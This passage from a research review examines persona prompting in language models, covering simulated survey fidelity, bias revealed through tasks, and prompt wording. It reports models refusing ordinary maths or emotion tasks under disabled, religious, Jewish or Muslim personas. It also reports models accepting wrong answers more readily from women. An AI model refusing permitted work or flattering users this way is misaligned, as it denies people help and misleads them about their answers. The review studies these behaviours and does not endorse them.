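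How researchers record answers may explain part of the conflict. Always taking the top-scoring answer, as in the Political Compass study, can turn a small difference in probability into a large gap. Wang, Shan and Ku averaged probabilities and acknowledge that other methods might enlarge the small gaps they found. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the study of Democratic and Republican personas sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities and still found gaps that were too wide.

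The trait probably matters too. Parties have well-known positions that a model can easily overapply, whereas few texts discuss what Catholics think about retirement income. Testing this would require measuring the gap and eta squared for several traits, using the same questions and models.

### Too little variety within a group

Studies agree much more about variety within groups. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a study based on a Korean survey, pairs of personas matched on sex, age, education and region gave identical answers to two questions 46% to 47% of the time. Pairs of real people matched the same way did so only 4% to 8% of the time.

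Giving personas detailed personal information doesn't make their answers vary as much as real people's. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", each from one person's answers to 500 questions. In 19 new studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 measures.

Personas with only a few traits inevitably vary less than real people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites Hu and Collier's finding that traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks. If traits explained exactly 10%, and every persona correctly gave its group's average answer, the variance between personas would be only 10% of the human variance, and their standard deviation would be √0.1, or about 32%, of the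 human one.

Four traits accounted for 48% of the variation in the personas' stance on ghosts, but the personas differed in little else. The same traits would probably account for much less of the variation among real believers and disbelievers, who also differ in upbringing, friends and experience.

Raising the temperature makes answers more varied but doesn't create different people. A persona that says ghosts exist on Monday and denies them on Tuesday adds to the spread, whereas most people give much the same answer twice. To separate the two kinds of variety, researchers can use a measure of reliability:

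reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within each persona's repeated answers)

If all the variety comes from random answers, reliability is zero. The party study found that higher temperatures, requests for diversity and invented life stories left one Qwen model's reliability at 33% to 59% of the human level. Giving each persona lasting quirks instead, such as being more conservative on one issue than other people with the same politics, raised reliability to 95% of the human level. The links between opinions remained about as realistic as with the noisier methods.

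Similar accuracy across groups doesn't rule out this problem. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports similar accuracy across gender, age and household type, but the errors were concentrated on questions that divided people and on people with unusual answers. A study of paranormal belief is likely to involve many such questions and people.

### An outsider's picture of the group

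*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests whether personas sound like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them. The researchers recruited 3,200 Americans covering 16 identities. Some answered questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 answered as each identity 100 times, and the researchers used six measures to check which set of human answers the models' answers more closely resembled.

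One question was what it is like to have a given identity in America. Testing four models on six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, this effect remained for people with impaired vision and non-binary people but mostly disappeared for White people. It was absent when the task was to judge how toxic a message was or to reword a text positively.

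The likely cause is that people seldom state their identity when they write, so models can't easily connect a text with the kind of person who wrote it. Text that does name a group may well come from outsiders. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. A real person with impaired vision may have no reason to mention their sight. The gender-diverse persona's answer about ghosts similarly attributed its open-mindedness to living outside traditional categories.

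Archetypes such as "faith healer" may be especially prone to this error, since a lot of writing about faith healers comes from journalists and critics. No one has tested this for ghost belief. A fairly easy test would be to ask faith healers to fill in the two ghost scales, ask other people to guess the healers' answers, and compare both sets with the persona's.

### Traits or earlier opinions

If traits explain so little, a person's other opinions might be a better guide. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, using the records of 5,775 users of Debate.org, a website where people voted on questions from religion to chess. Nine open models predicted whether a user would agree with a statement when given no information about the user, only demographic details, only the user's earlier opinions, or both. The earlier opinions were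 the oldest 80% of each user's votes, and the models predicted the newest 20%.

The scores below are macro F1 percentages averaged over the nine models. The F1 score for "agree" combines the share of a model's "agree" predictions that are right with the share of real "agree" votes it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "agree" and "disagree". Guessing scores about 50.

| Topic | No information | Demographics | Earlier opinions | Both |
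|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Science | 54.5 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

Overall, demographics helped about as much as earlier opinions, and slightly more on religion and politics. On sports and entertainment, earlier opinions helped more, and adding demographics to them slightly lowered the score. The team suggests that religious and political beliefs are closely tied to group identity, while tastes depend more on personal experience.

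However, the demographic details included the user's political and religious beliefs, such as "Libertarian" or "Agnostic", which come close to revealing the answer to a question about God. The results therefore don't show that age, gender or income predicts religious belief well. Debate.org users also aren't typical of the public, and the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

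Religiosity, the trait with the largest effect in the ghost thesis, has a similar problem because it is also the trait closest to a belief about the supernatural. Age and gender are much less informative about a person's beliefs.

A persona built from traits alone can represent a group's average at best, not a particular person's views, and it leaves the model to fill in everything else. Adding earlier opinions makes personas more individual, but Peng and colleagues found that the gain depends on the measure. Their digital twins ranked people better than personas with only 14 demographic facts, with a higher correlation with the real answers, but were not significantly closer to the exact answers people gave.

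Researchers who add opinions to a persona also have to choose them carefully. Views on fate or alternative medicine could make the persona more lifelike, but a view on the afterlife might reveal the answer to a question about ghosts.

### Values in different countries

The World Values Survey polls people in many countries on subjects such as religion, immigration and corruption. Chen and colleagues used 16 of its questions to compare models with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with similar traits. When the models had to give a single answer, they correctly predicted 17% to 25% of individual answers, compared with 39% for the lookup table. When the team asked for probabilities instead, most models came much closer to the spread of opinion in the whole sample. A model may therefore be able to estimate how common an opinion is but fail to predict who holds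 it.

A smaller comparison in a Leiden bachelor's thesis, *Examining the Expression of Human Values in Persona-assigned Prompting in LLMs* (Hillenaar, 2025), was inconclusive. Hillenaar gave GPT-4.1 ten of the survey's questions under 12 personas for each of six countries. On a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to real people's answers, the American personas scored 0.94 on a question about choosing between freedom and equality, while the Argentinian personas scored 0.21 on one about avoiding going out at night for safety. Overall, the model didn't match people significantly better with personas than without them (p = 0.45).

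The thesis's averages aren't reliable enough to support a stronger conclusion. It gives an average similarity of 0.436 for the model without a persona, but the ten scores behind that figure average 0.484. It also compares the answers given without a persona to an average of all six countries, but compares each country's personas to that country alone, so the two scores measure similarity to different targets.

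### When a persona doesn't need to match people

Some researchers reply that a persona can be informative even if it doesn't resemble any real person. Hillenaar concludes that persona prompts are better at exposing hidden biases than at reducing them, and Malone and colleagues describe belief prediction as partly a way to diagnose the model.

This reply works when the conclusion is about the model. If Llama gives devout personas higher rigidity scores than non-religious ones, it associates devotion with rigidity, regardless of how rigid devout people actually are. A simulated survey is invalid if the model follows the persona label rather than how real members of the group answer, but a probe of the model's associations is meant to detect this behavior.

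Personas also don't need to match real people when the aim is to collect a wide range of ideas, such as possible harms of a new app. But Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that getting that range doesn't require sensitive traits like race or gender. Random personas with hobbies and pets gave the widest range of answers in three of their four models.

Before calling a model's association between devoutness and rigidity a bias, a researcher needs to compare the personas with real devout people. The personas' rigidity could be a stereotype, an exaggeration or an accurate picture, and the model's answers alone can't show which. Claims about which groups a model represents worst require the same kind of comparison.

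Even a conclusion about the model needs a control. In the study of text ratings, every profile that gave only a gender or only a race raised the instruction-tuned models' average politeness ratings. A researcher who compared just one of these profiles with the no-persona baseline might have attributed the increase to the trait, when it came largely from having any profile. Comparing two personas that differ only in that trait avoids this mistake.

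## Tasks that reveal bias without asking for beliefs

To test for bias indirectly, researchers give a persona a task whose right answer doesn't depend on identity, then treat any change in accuracy, refusals or judgement as evidence of an assumption about the group. For example, a multiplication problem has the same answer whoever solves it. If a model reliably solves such problems as an able-bodied person but fails or refuses as a disabled person, its responses probably reflect an assumption about that group, and researchers can show that the assumption is unfair without surveying disabled people.

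A difference in task scores between personas suggests bias only if the trait that separates them gives no reason to expect one. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested 162 personas on seven models and found that average scores on a general knowledge exam rose with the persona's level of education. That isn't clearly bias, since a model that misses a university-level question while playing someone who left school early may just be playing the role well.

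The researcher also has to rule out the effect of wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth did this by running 30 versions of "a helpful assistant", which should all behave alike. On every model and dataset, scores varied more across the real personas than across these versions, so wording alone didn't explain the differences between personas.

### Reasoning tests

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Runs Deep*, tested 19 personas on 24 datasets covering subjects such as maths, law, medicine, programming and ethics. Their main model was the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. They used three persona instructions, which Heemskerk later borrowed, and ran each one three times. The baseline was a persona described only as "a human", which scored about the same as the model with no persona. This table shows the number of datasets on which each persona scored significantly worse than the baseline.

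| Group | Datasets with a significant drop |
|---|---|
| Disability | Physically disabled 23, able-bodied 2 |
| Religion | Religious 21, atheist 20, Christian 17, Jewish 8 |
| Politics | Trump supporter 12, lifelong Republican 8, lifelong Democrat 5, Obama supporter 2 |
| Race | African 4, Hispanic 2, Asian 1, Caucasian 0 |
| Gender | Non-binary 3, transgender woman 1, transgender man 1, man 0, woman 0 |

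On average, the physically disabled and religious personas were more than 35% less accurate than the human persona. The disabled persona's accuracy fell by 64% on high-school world history, which makes no physical demands, and the religious persona's fell by 69% on college chemistry.

Many of the gaps follow stereotypes. The religious persona scored 33% lower than the atheist in the natural sciences, and the Trump supporter scored 27% lower than the Obama supporter on ethics. But stereotypes about ability don't easily explain why the atheist persona did worse than "a human" on 20 datasets. Perhaps any mention of religion made the model more cautious. The disability result is clearer because the able-bodied persona, which also mentions physical ability, did worse on only two datasets.

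When Gupta and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly, it denied that disability affects mathematical ability. But when given the persona of a disabled person, it declined to do maths because of the disability. They conclude that training has taught the model to reject stereotypes explicitly without removing the underlying associations.

The persona instruction may cause part of the drop, since telling the model to mirror a persona's "knowledge and abilities" could suggest that those abilities are limited. It can't explain the whole effect, because the human persona came with the same instructions. But the wording matters, since the disabled persona's average drop was 53% under one of the three instructions, compared with 40% across all three.

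Gupta and colleagues tried telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human. These instructions hardly helped, and the last one widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions did help. This suggests that part of the problem is the background the model fills in when the prompt doesn't give one, much as Llama filled in missing ages and religions in the ghost pilot. The fix is hard to use because a developer rarely knows in advance which expertise a conversation will need.

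### Refusals as a measure of bias

Refusals can be unusually direct evidence because they often include a stated reason. When given the persona of a Trump supporter, ChatGPT-3.5 declined a chemistry question, and its stated reason was that it believed in supporting the president's policies "rather than focusing on scientific knowledge". Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% of errors for personas defined by race, gender or politics. The ghost study had no refusals, so it lacks this kind of evidence.

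Counting refusals alone would miss errors made without an explanation. To find these, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions both had answered. The gap between the able-bodied and disabled personas shrank, but the Trump supporter still scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter on college maths. This is one of the larger gaps and comes from a single run, so the exact figure is unreliable.

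Refusals can also have little to do with what a model assumes about a group. In the study by Luz de Araujo and Roth, Google's Gemma 7B refused 29% of the time with the persona "black person" and 3% of the time with "african-american person". On questionnaires about social attitudes, GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse with the persona "homosexual person" as with "gay person". The labels in each pair describe nearly the same people, so a belief about the group can't easily explain these gaps. Safety training has probably made the models more likely to refuse in response to certain words.

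The reasons models give aren't always reliable either. GPT-4 refused 23% of the attitude questions when playing the socialist revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg and 98% when playing the Austrian far-right politician Jörg Haider. It said it couldn't answer as a real person, a reason that applies equally to both. Refusing to voice an extremist may well be sensible, but the stated reason doesn't explain why GPT-4 refused so much more often as Haider.

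Refusals need to be sorted by reason before their rate can count as evidence of a stereotype. A refusal on the grounds that a disabled person can't do maths reveals an assumption about disabled people, while a generic refusal to help shows only that something in the prompt was treated as risky. Generic refusals can still be unfair, because they make the model less useful to anyone who wants to discuss the group mentioned in the prompt.

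### Emotions attributed to religious personas

*Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) contains both kinds of evidence. The researchers gave seven models 7,586 descriptions of events from people's lives, such as a grandmother's death, and asked which emotion a persona would mainly feel. Eighteen personas were Jewish, Catholic, Protestant, Muslim, Buddhist or Hindu, with a cultural, practising and devout version of each. Another was non-religious.

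Llama 2 13B refused 56% of the prompts with a Jewish persona and 32% of those with a Muslim one, but almost none with a non-religious one. Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o almost never refused. The team suspects that Llama 2 learned to associate Judaism and Islam with toxic content, because much of the research on language and religion concerns antisemitism and Islamophobia. If so, an attempt to protect these groups led the model to refuse their personas more often.

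When the models did answer, some repeatedly gave the same emotion. Llama 2 7B received 22,758 prompts for each persona, with three persona instructions for each event. We calculated from the study's counts that it answered "compassion" 49% of the time as a devout Buddhist and less than 1% of the time as a devout Catholic. It answered "shame" 42% of the time as a devout Jew, compared with 10% to 13% as a devout Muslim, Catholic or Protestant.

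The right answers to this task may depend on identity, unlike those to a maths problem. Religions teach their followers to cultivate certain emotions, and compassion is central to Buddhism. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues discuss whether the models are stereotyping or making an educated guess, and lean towards stereotyping. They point out that Buddhism values joy and equanimity as much as compassion, but the models mention them much less often. Their best evidence is that, for Hindus, the Llama 2 models often answered "ahimsa", the principle of non-violence, whereas the Llama 3 models mostly answered "krodha", or wrath, which Hinduism discourages. At least one of these answers must be a poor guide to how Hindus react to everyday events.

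Measuring how inaccurate the models are would require answers from followers of each religion. Some models also stereotype less strongly than others. GPT-4o, for example, attributed similar emotions to every religion except Buddhism.

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compares the emotions of personas reacting to the same news headlines. It found that telling models whether a headline was true changed the tone of the reactions but left the differences between racial groups intact.

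### Whether the accuracy gaps have lasted

Later tests found smaller gaps in some but not all models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 39 percentage points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". Averaged over three datasets, GPT-4's best and worst personas were less than 5 points apart. TruthfulQA is an awkward test of bias because some of its questions are about superstitions. The atheist persona consistently beat the religious ones, but a model that affirms something supernatural in a religious persona may be staying in character rather than reasoning badly.

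The largest null result comes from *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave four models 1,800 multiple-choice questions under personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five were statistically significant, and only two remained so after correction for multiple tests. Chance alone could have produced about 36, since each test had up to a 5% chance of a false positive.

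This study and *Bias Runs Deep* mostly tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Sorokovikova and colleagues included no disabled or religious personas, which had by far the largest drops in the earlier study. They also used a plain instruction such as "You are a female" and asked for a single letter, which left no room for reasoning that could end in a refusal. Newer models may also be less biased, but testing that would require running the original personas and instructions on them.

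Small effects seem common, at least for age and gender. In *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, the persona's age and gender had almost no significant effect on how GPT models judged marketing images.

Larger effects appear when a model carries out a task in several steps. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tested three models on shopping, household planning, database queries, computer commands and a card game. DeepSeek-V3's card game score fell from 71 to 45 when it took on the persona of someone from Africa. Scores on the database and computer command tasks usually changed by no more than 5 points.

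Stereotypes probably don't explain all of these drops. Every racial or geographic persona, including the White one, lowered the card game scores of GPT-4o mini and Qwen3. The White persona caused Qwen3's largest drop, from 62 to 38, but raised DeepSeek's score by 6 points. The persona prompts also opened with two turns of conversation that the baseline lacked, which could account for some of the drop. A neutral persona with the same opening would have shown how much. Some of the smaller effects may also be noise. All the household planning scores are even numbers, as they would be if there were only 50 tasks. A 4-point change would then be a difference of two tasks.

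A persona can also score better on bias while scoring worse on accuracy. One of the datasets that Luz de Araujo and Roth used describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them did something wrong. In half the questions the text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". All 18 personas whose own group appeared in the questions ranked better for bias against that group than for bias overall, but worse for accuracy. They tended to choose someone from their own group when they should have said "unknown", and did so more often when that choice went against the stereotype. Reporting only the bias score would have made this look like an improvement.

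### Grading and salary advice

Sorokovikova and colleagues found that models with almost no bias on multiple-choice questions did show bias when the user, rather than the model, was given an identity. In one experiment, the user stated their sex, answered a question and asked whether the answer was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. The team suggests that training may have made models more agreeable towards groups that are often stereotyped. This is of little help to students, who need to know which of their answers are wrong.

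In another experiment, the user was applying for a job in Denver and asked what salary to request. The prompt specified the field and whether the job was junior or senior, and each model answered 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 showed significant differences, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Women often received lower figures than men, and refugees mostly received lower figures than expatriates. The team then combined the traits with the highest and lowest average salaries. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the models advised a "male Asian expatriate" to ask for significantly more than a "female Hispanic refugee".

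A refugee might have less local work experience than an expatriate, which could justify the difference in advice. The difference between men and women is harder to defend, because the job is the same. Advising women to request less might seem realistic because they earn less on average, but following that advice would help preserve the pay gap.

These experiments measure something different from persona prompts. In the multiple-choice test, the model plays a woman, while in the grading and pay advice tasks it responds to one. A model could do well at one and badly at the other. The direction of the bias also depends on the task. The models were more generous to women when grading and less generous when advising on pay, so an average across the two might suggest that they treat men and women equally.

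### Judging hate speech

Judging whether a post is hateful is more subjective than solving a maths problem, but researchers can still compare a model's labels with those of human annotators. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* made this comparison for 500 social media posts that annotators had labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. Three models labelled each post under 21 personas and listed the words that led to each decision.

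Personas improved the labels for Mistral Medium in 11 of the 21 cases and worsened them for Qwen3 32B in 16. No persona significantly improved the choice of words in any model, and some made it worse.

The personas may have improved the labels by making the models more lenient, rather than by helping them understand the posts. All three models judged posts too harshly, and 301 of the 500 posts were normal, so any persona that made a model more lenient would look more accurate. The better-performing personas, including the male, white, right-wing and atheist ones, did flag fewer posts by mistake. With Mistral, the atheist persona did best or nearly best whether a post was about gender, race or nobody in particular, which looks more like a general change in strictness than insight into any group.

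Political personas disagreed the most. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Mistral's political personas scored 0.57, while personas that differed in any other trait scored at least 0.83. This fits the political questionnaires, where a stated position changed answers far more than a demographic label did.

The personas changed the models' writing style more than which words they listed. For one post, GPT-OSS, playing a person with no formal education, wrote "I ain't never been to school much." A researcher who looked only at the labels would have missed this caricature. The lists of words, like the ghost personas' explanations, may not show what drove the decision.

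On two less sensitive tasks, adding a persona never significantly improved the match with annotators of the same age group and ethnicity as the persona. For film reviews, it lowered Qwen3's score for young Black women by 9 points.

### Evidence that suits the persona

The tasks so far reveal assumptions about groups. A task can also measure rigidity if it shows whether a persona treats evidence differently depending on the conclusion it supports. Psychologists call treating evidence this way motivated reasoning, and people often do it to protect their identity or political side.

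*Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for motivated reasoning, using eight personas that covered four political and demographic attributes. The models did two tasks taken from studies of people. The first was to tell true headlines from misinformation, and models with a persona were up to 9% worse at this than models without one. The second was to evaluate numerical evidence. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to judge evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics.

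An invented example shows how numerical evidence can catch motivated reasoning.

| Invented data | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share of cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned handguns | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| Cities that didn't | 100 | 20 | 83% |

Crime fell in a larger share of the cities without a gun ban, even though it fell in 200 cities with a ban and only 100 without one. Someone who favours gun control may stop at the counts, while someone who opposes it has a reason to go on and calculate the shares. Swapping the labels on the rows reverses the right answer without making the arithmetic any harder.

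The useful measure is the difference between a persona's accuracy when the answer suits its views and when it doesn't. A persona that scores 90% in both cases weighs evidence fairly, however strong its opinions, while one that scores 50% in both may just be bad at arithmetic. A persona that scores 95% when the answer suits it and 50% when it doesn't is 90% more likely to be right in the first case. The same is true of one that scores 19% and 10%, so the relative figure should be reported with the underlying scores. The figures of 9% and 90% are the largest effects, not typical ones.

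These tasks avoid the main problem with the ghost study's rigidity scale, because the model doesn't have to interpret a word like "scepticism". They also separate stance from rigidity. A researcher could give Heemskerk's medium and neuroscientist a table of instrument readings from supposedly haunted and ordinary houses, then swap the labels. If the neuroscientist misread only the tables that favoured ghosts, that would be better evidence of dogmatic disbelief than a self-rating of 7.

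One objection is that people with strong prior beliefs can reasonably doubt a surprising result. That could justify doubts about whether handgun bans work, but it is a poor reason to misreport what the table shows. Another objection is that the model may be able to read the table correctly but give a wrong answer because it is imitating a partisan. In that case, the result shows that the model associates the identity with biased reasoning, not that it can't read the table. Either way, a user who wants reliable answers from an assistant with a persona gets the same wrong answer.

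Prompts meant to reduce the bias mostly failed, as they had in *Bias Runs Deep*. But the persona does seem to matter. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies with what they call base models, which didn't behave as people are expected to. The studies used different tasks, so this isn't a direct comparison. Running the same tables on the same models with and without a persona would settle whether the persona matters.

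### Where tasks and self-ratings disagree

A self-rating can't reveal an assumption that the model denies when asked, as ChatGPT-3.5 did with assumptions about disability. Tasks can reveal it, but they provide little information about stance, because a persona might read every table correctly and still believe in ghosts.

When researchers measure the same trait through self-ratings and behavioural tasks, the results often conflict. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models an agreeable persona, and their self-rated agreeableness rose sharply. To test whether their behaviour also changed, the team asked the models for an opinion on a moral dilemma, then asked again after a user had disagreed. The persona had almost no effect on how often the models gave way (p = 0.67). Across all the traits and tasks, only about 24% of the links between self-ratings and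 behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A model's answers about itself can match its behaviour better when both are measured in the same conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a sufficiently detailed questionnaire predicted models' behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs when the task came in the same conversation. When the task came in a separate conversation, the questionnaire no longer predicted giving way to the user, but it still predicted how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Within one conversation, a model may partly be acting on what it has just said about itself. A study that compares self-rated rigidity with behaviour on a task should therefore measure them in separate conversations.

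Personas' stated beliefs and their behavior on tasks sometimes agree in part. Luz de Araujo and Roth asked personas about their social attitudes and then had them rate tweets. In most models, as among human annotators, those who considered hate speech more harmful also rated tweets targeting Black people as more offensive. Human annotators with more racist beliefs rated those tweets as less offensive and tweets written in African-American English as more offensive, a pattern that indicates prejudice. In most models, personas' stated attitudes roughly predicted how strict their ratings would be but didn't predict this pattern.

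## How the wording of the persona prompt changes the result

A researcher who wants a model to answer as a Hispanic woman can write "You are a Hispanic woman", ask the model to think of a Hispanic woman, or show it an interview in which the interviewee has already given her gender and ethnicity. All three describe the same person but can produce different answers, so an apparent bias may depend on the wording. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 studies to see which wordings are common. Of these, 44 described the persona in ordinary language, and some used more than one wording.

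| Choice | Option | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to introduce the role | Direct | "You are a Hispanic woman" | 30 |
| | Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman" | 14 |
| | Interview | The persona answers questions about gender and ethnicity | 4 |
| How to give the trait | Stated outright | "a Hispanic woman" | 26 |
| | Form field | "a person of gender 'female'" | 12 |
| | Name | "Ms. Garcia" | 4 |

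Most of the reviewed studies put the persona in the user's message rather than the system prompt.

### The model's identity or the user's

A prompt can give an identity to the model or to the person talking to it. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes, does both. It uses prompts that begin "You are" and name a role, such as a chief financial officer or an environmental campaigner, to test how far the role moves the model's position. It uses prompts that begin "I am" and name an identity to test for sycophancy.

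If Llama answers that ghosts exist after reading "You are devoutly religious", it is playing a part as instructed, and the answer shows what it associates with devout people. If it answers this way after a user writes "I am devoutly religious", it has changed its own answer to suit that user. The role-play should be compared with real devout people's answers, whereas a factual answer to a user should usually be the same whoever asks.

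Researchers often use "persona" for an identity assigned to either the model or the user, which makes their results easy to confuse. Lutz and colleagues assigned identities to the model, while the two large studies of persona cues described below assigned them to the user.

### Nine ways to assign the same identity

Lutz and colleagues combined the three introductions with the three ways of giving a trait to make nine prompt types, and phrased each one two ways. They tested 15 groups (five ethnic groups, each with three genders) on five open models. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios as each persona, and for eight of the groups they also answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys.

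Real groups differ in their opinions, so the survey answers should differ too. The team argues that race and gender alone shouldn't determine how people describe themselves, and treats large differences in the self-descriptions and bios as signs of stereotyping. It used four main measures:

- Marked words are words that appear significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas. More marked words suggest more stereotyping.
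- Semantic diversity is the average difference in meaning between answers from the same group.
- Language switching is the share of answers that aren't in English, although every prompt was.
- Opinion distance is the earth mover's distance between the model's survey answers and the real group's, so lower is better.

This table shows the estimated effect of changing one part of the prompt. Names are compared with stating the trait outright, and interviews are compared with the "You are" wording.

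| Model | Marked words, name | Marked words, interview | Opinion distance, name | Opinion distance, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | +0.005 | −0.019 |
| OLMo-2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | +0.001 | −0.006 |

Using names or an interview format in the prompt reduced the number of marked words in every model. Switching between the two phrasings of the same prompt changed that number by less than two. Names also made the answers more diverse in every model, and interviews did so in three of the five. The largest effect was on which language the model answered in. When OLMo-2 32B described itself as a Hispanic persona with the trait stated outright, 72% of its answers to "You are" and 99% of its answers to "Think of" were not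 in English, compared with none in the interview format.

The evidence for names is weaker than for interviews. Interviews brought the survey answers slightly but significantly closer to real people's in four of the five models. Names did so in one model and made the match worse in another. Names may also lead to fewer marked words, the sign of reduced stereotyping, simply because the model doesn't connect them with the intended group, and not because it portrays that group better. For example, one model turned "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname was chosen to suggest a Black American, into a history enthusiast from Paris.

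One drawback of interviews is that models broke character more often. Gemma did so in every answer for some combinations of prompt and group, particularly in interviews with non-binary personas. The team removed these answers before measuring stereotypes, so Gemma's results cover only the answers in which it stayed in character.

The smallest OLMo model did best overall, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma, two of the largest models, did worst. On the surveys, OLMo-2 7B had an average opinion distance of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Llama 3.3 70B was good at picking each group's most common answer, but it did no better than random for most groups and prompts because it was overconfident. In 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 99.9%, and real groups rarely agree that closely.

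Some of that error can be corrected. In a separate comparison with human surveys, Zhou and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature removed most of the disadvantage of models that respond strongly to personas, but didn't correct mistakes about which groups agree more with a statement. Overconfidence on surveys also wouldn't explain why the larger models used more stereotyped language in their self-descriptions.

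### Six ways to reveal who the user is

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the bias researchers find in a model depends on how it gets information about the user. Each of the ten personas was a user with one known trait (gender, ethnicity or age group). The researchers conveyed the trait through an outright statement, a name or an earlier conversation. They put statements and names in either the system prompt or the user's message, and used conversations written by either people or models, for six cues in total.

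Seven models gave more than 10 million responses to 1,666 questions on medical, legal and salary advice, government benefits, political issues and medical misinformation. In one task, the models judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and their judgments were compared with Reddit users' verdicts.

Average answers were very similar across cues, with rank correlations from 0.91 to 0.96, but the gaps between groups varied by cue. This table shows three of those gaps, averaged over the models.

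| Cue | Salary advice: aged 55+ minus 18–34 | Advice to seek medical care: Black minus White | Agreement with Reddit: Black minus White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in user's message | +$7,849 | +8.9 points | −4.0 points |
| Stated in system prompt | +$5,286 | +5.3 | −1.1 |
| Name in user's message | +$58 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Name in system prompt | +$78 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Conversation written by a person | −$177 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
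| Conversation written by a model | +$276 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

A study would report a large age bias in salary advice if its prompts stated the user's age, but almost none if they used names instead. On the Reddit task, the direction of the racial gap depends on how the prompt signals race.

An invented example shows how the answers can correlate so closely while the gaps differ. Suppose a model advises two groups of users on whether to see a doctor. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

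| Symptom | Group A, conversation | Group B, conversation | Group A, stated | Group B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cold | 11 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Sore back | 41 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| High fever | 71 | 69 | 66 | 74 |
| Chest pain | 91 | 89 | 86 | 94 |
| Average | 53.5 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 56.5 |

The rank correlation between the eight answers for one cue and the eight for the other is 0.90, even though group A is 2 points ahead under one cue and 8 points behind under the other. The correlation is high because answers differ much more between symptoms than between groups, with chest pain getting far more "yes" answers than a cold under both cues. If we subtract each symptom's average (10, 40, 70 or 90) from its answers, only the group differences remain, and the correlation between the cues becomes −1.

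Weeber and colleagues counted significant gaps in 24 combinations of task and trait. They found gaps in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the trait, in one when the system prompt gave a name, and in nine when the cue was a human-written conversation. Another cue revealed exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. They suggest that models treat an outright statement as a request for a tailored answer, and that text in the user's message has more influence because it comes later. However, they note that Neumann and colleagues found more bias when the system prompt contained the information, so the effect of position isn't settled.

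The sizes of the gaps are better evidence than the counts of significant gaps, because with this many answers even a gap of about one point could be significant. The results for human-written conversations also depend on only five conversations per persona, and the team didn't control their topics. A racial gap of 1.2 points on the Reddit task might reflect what those few people happened to discuss.

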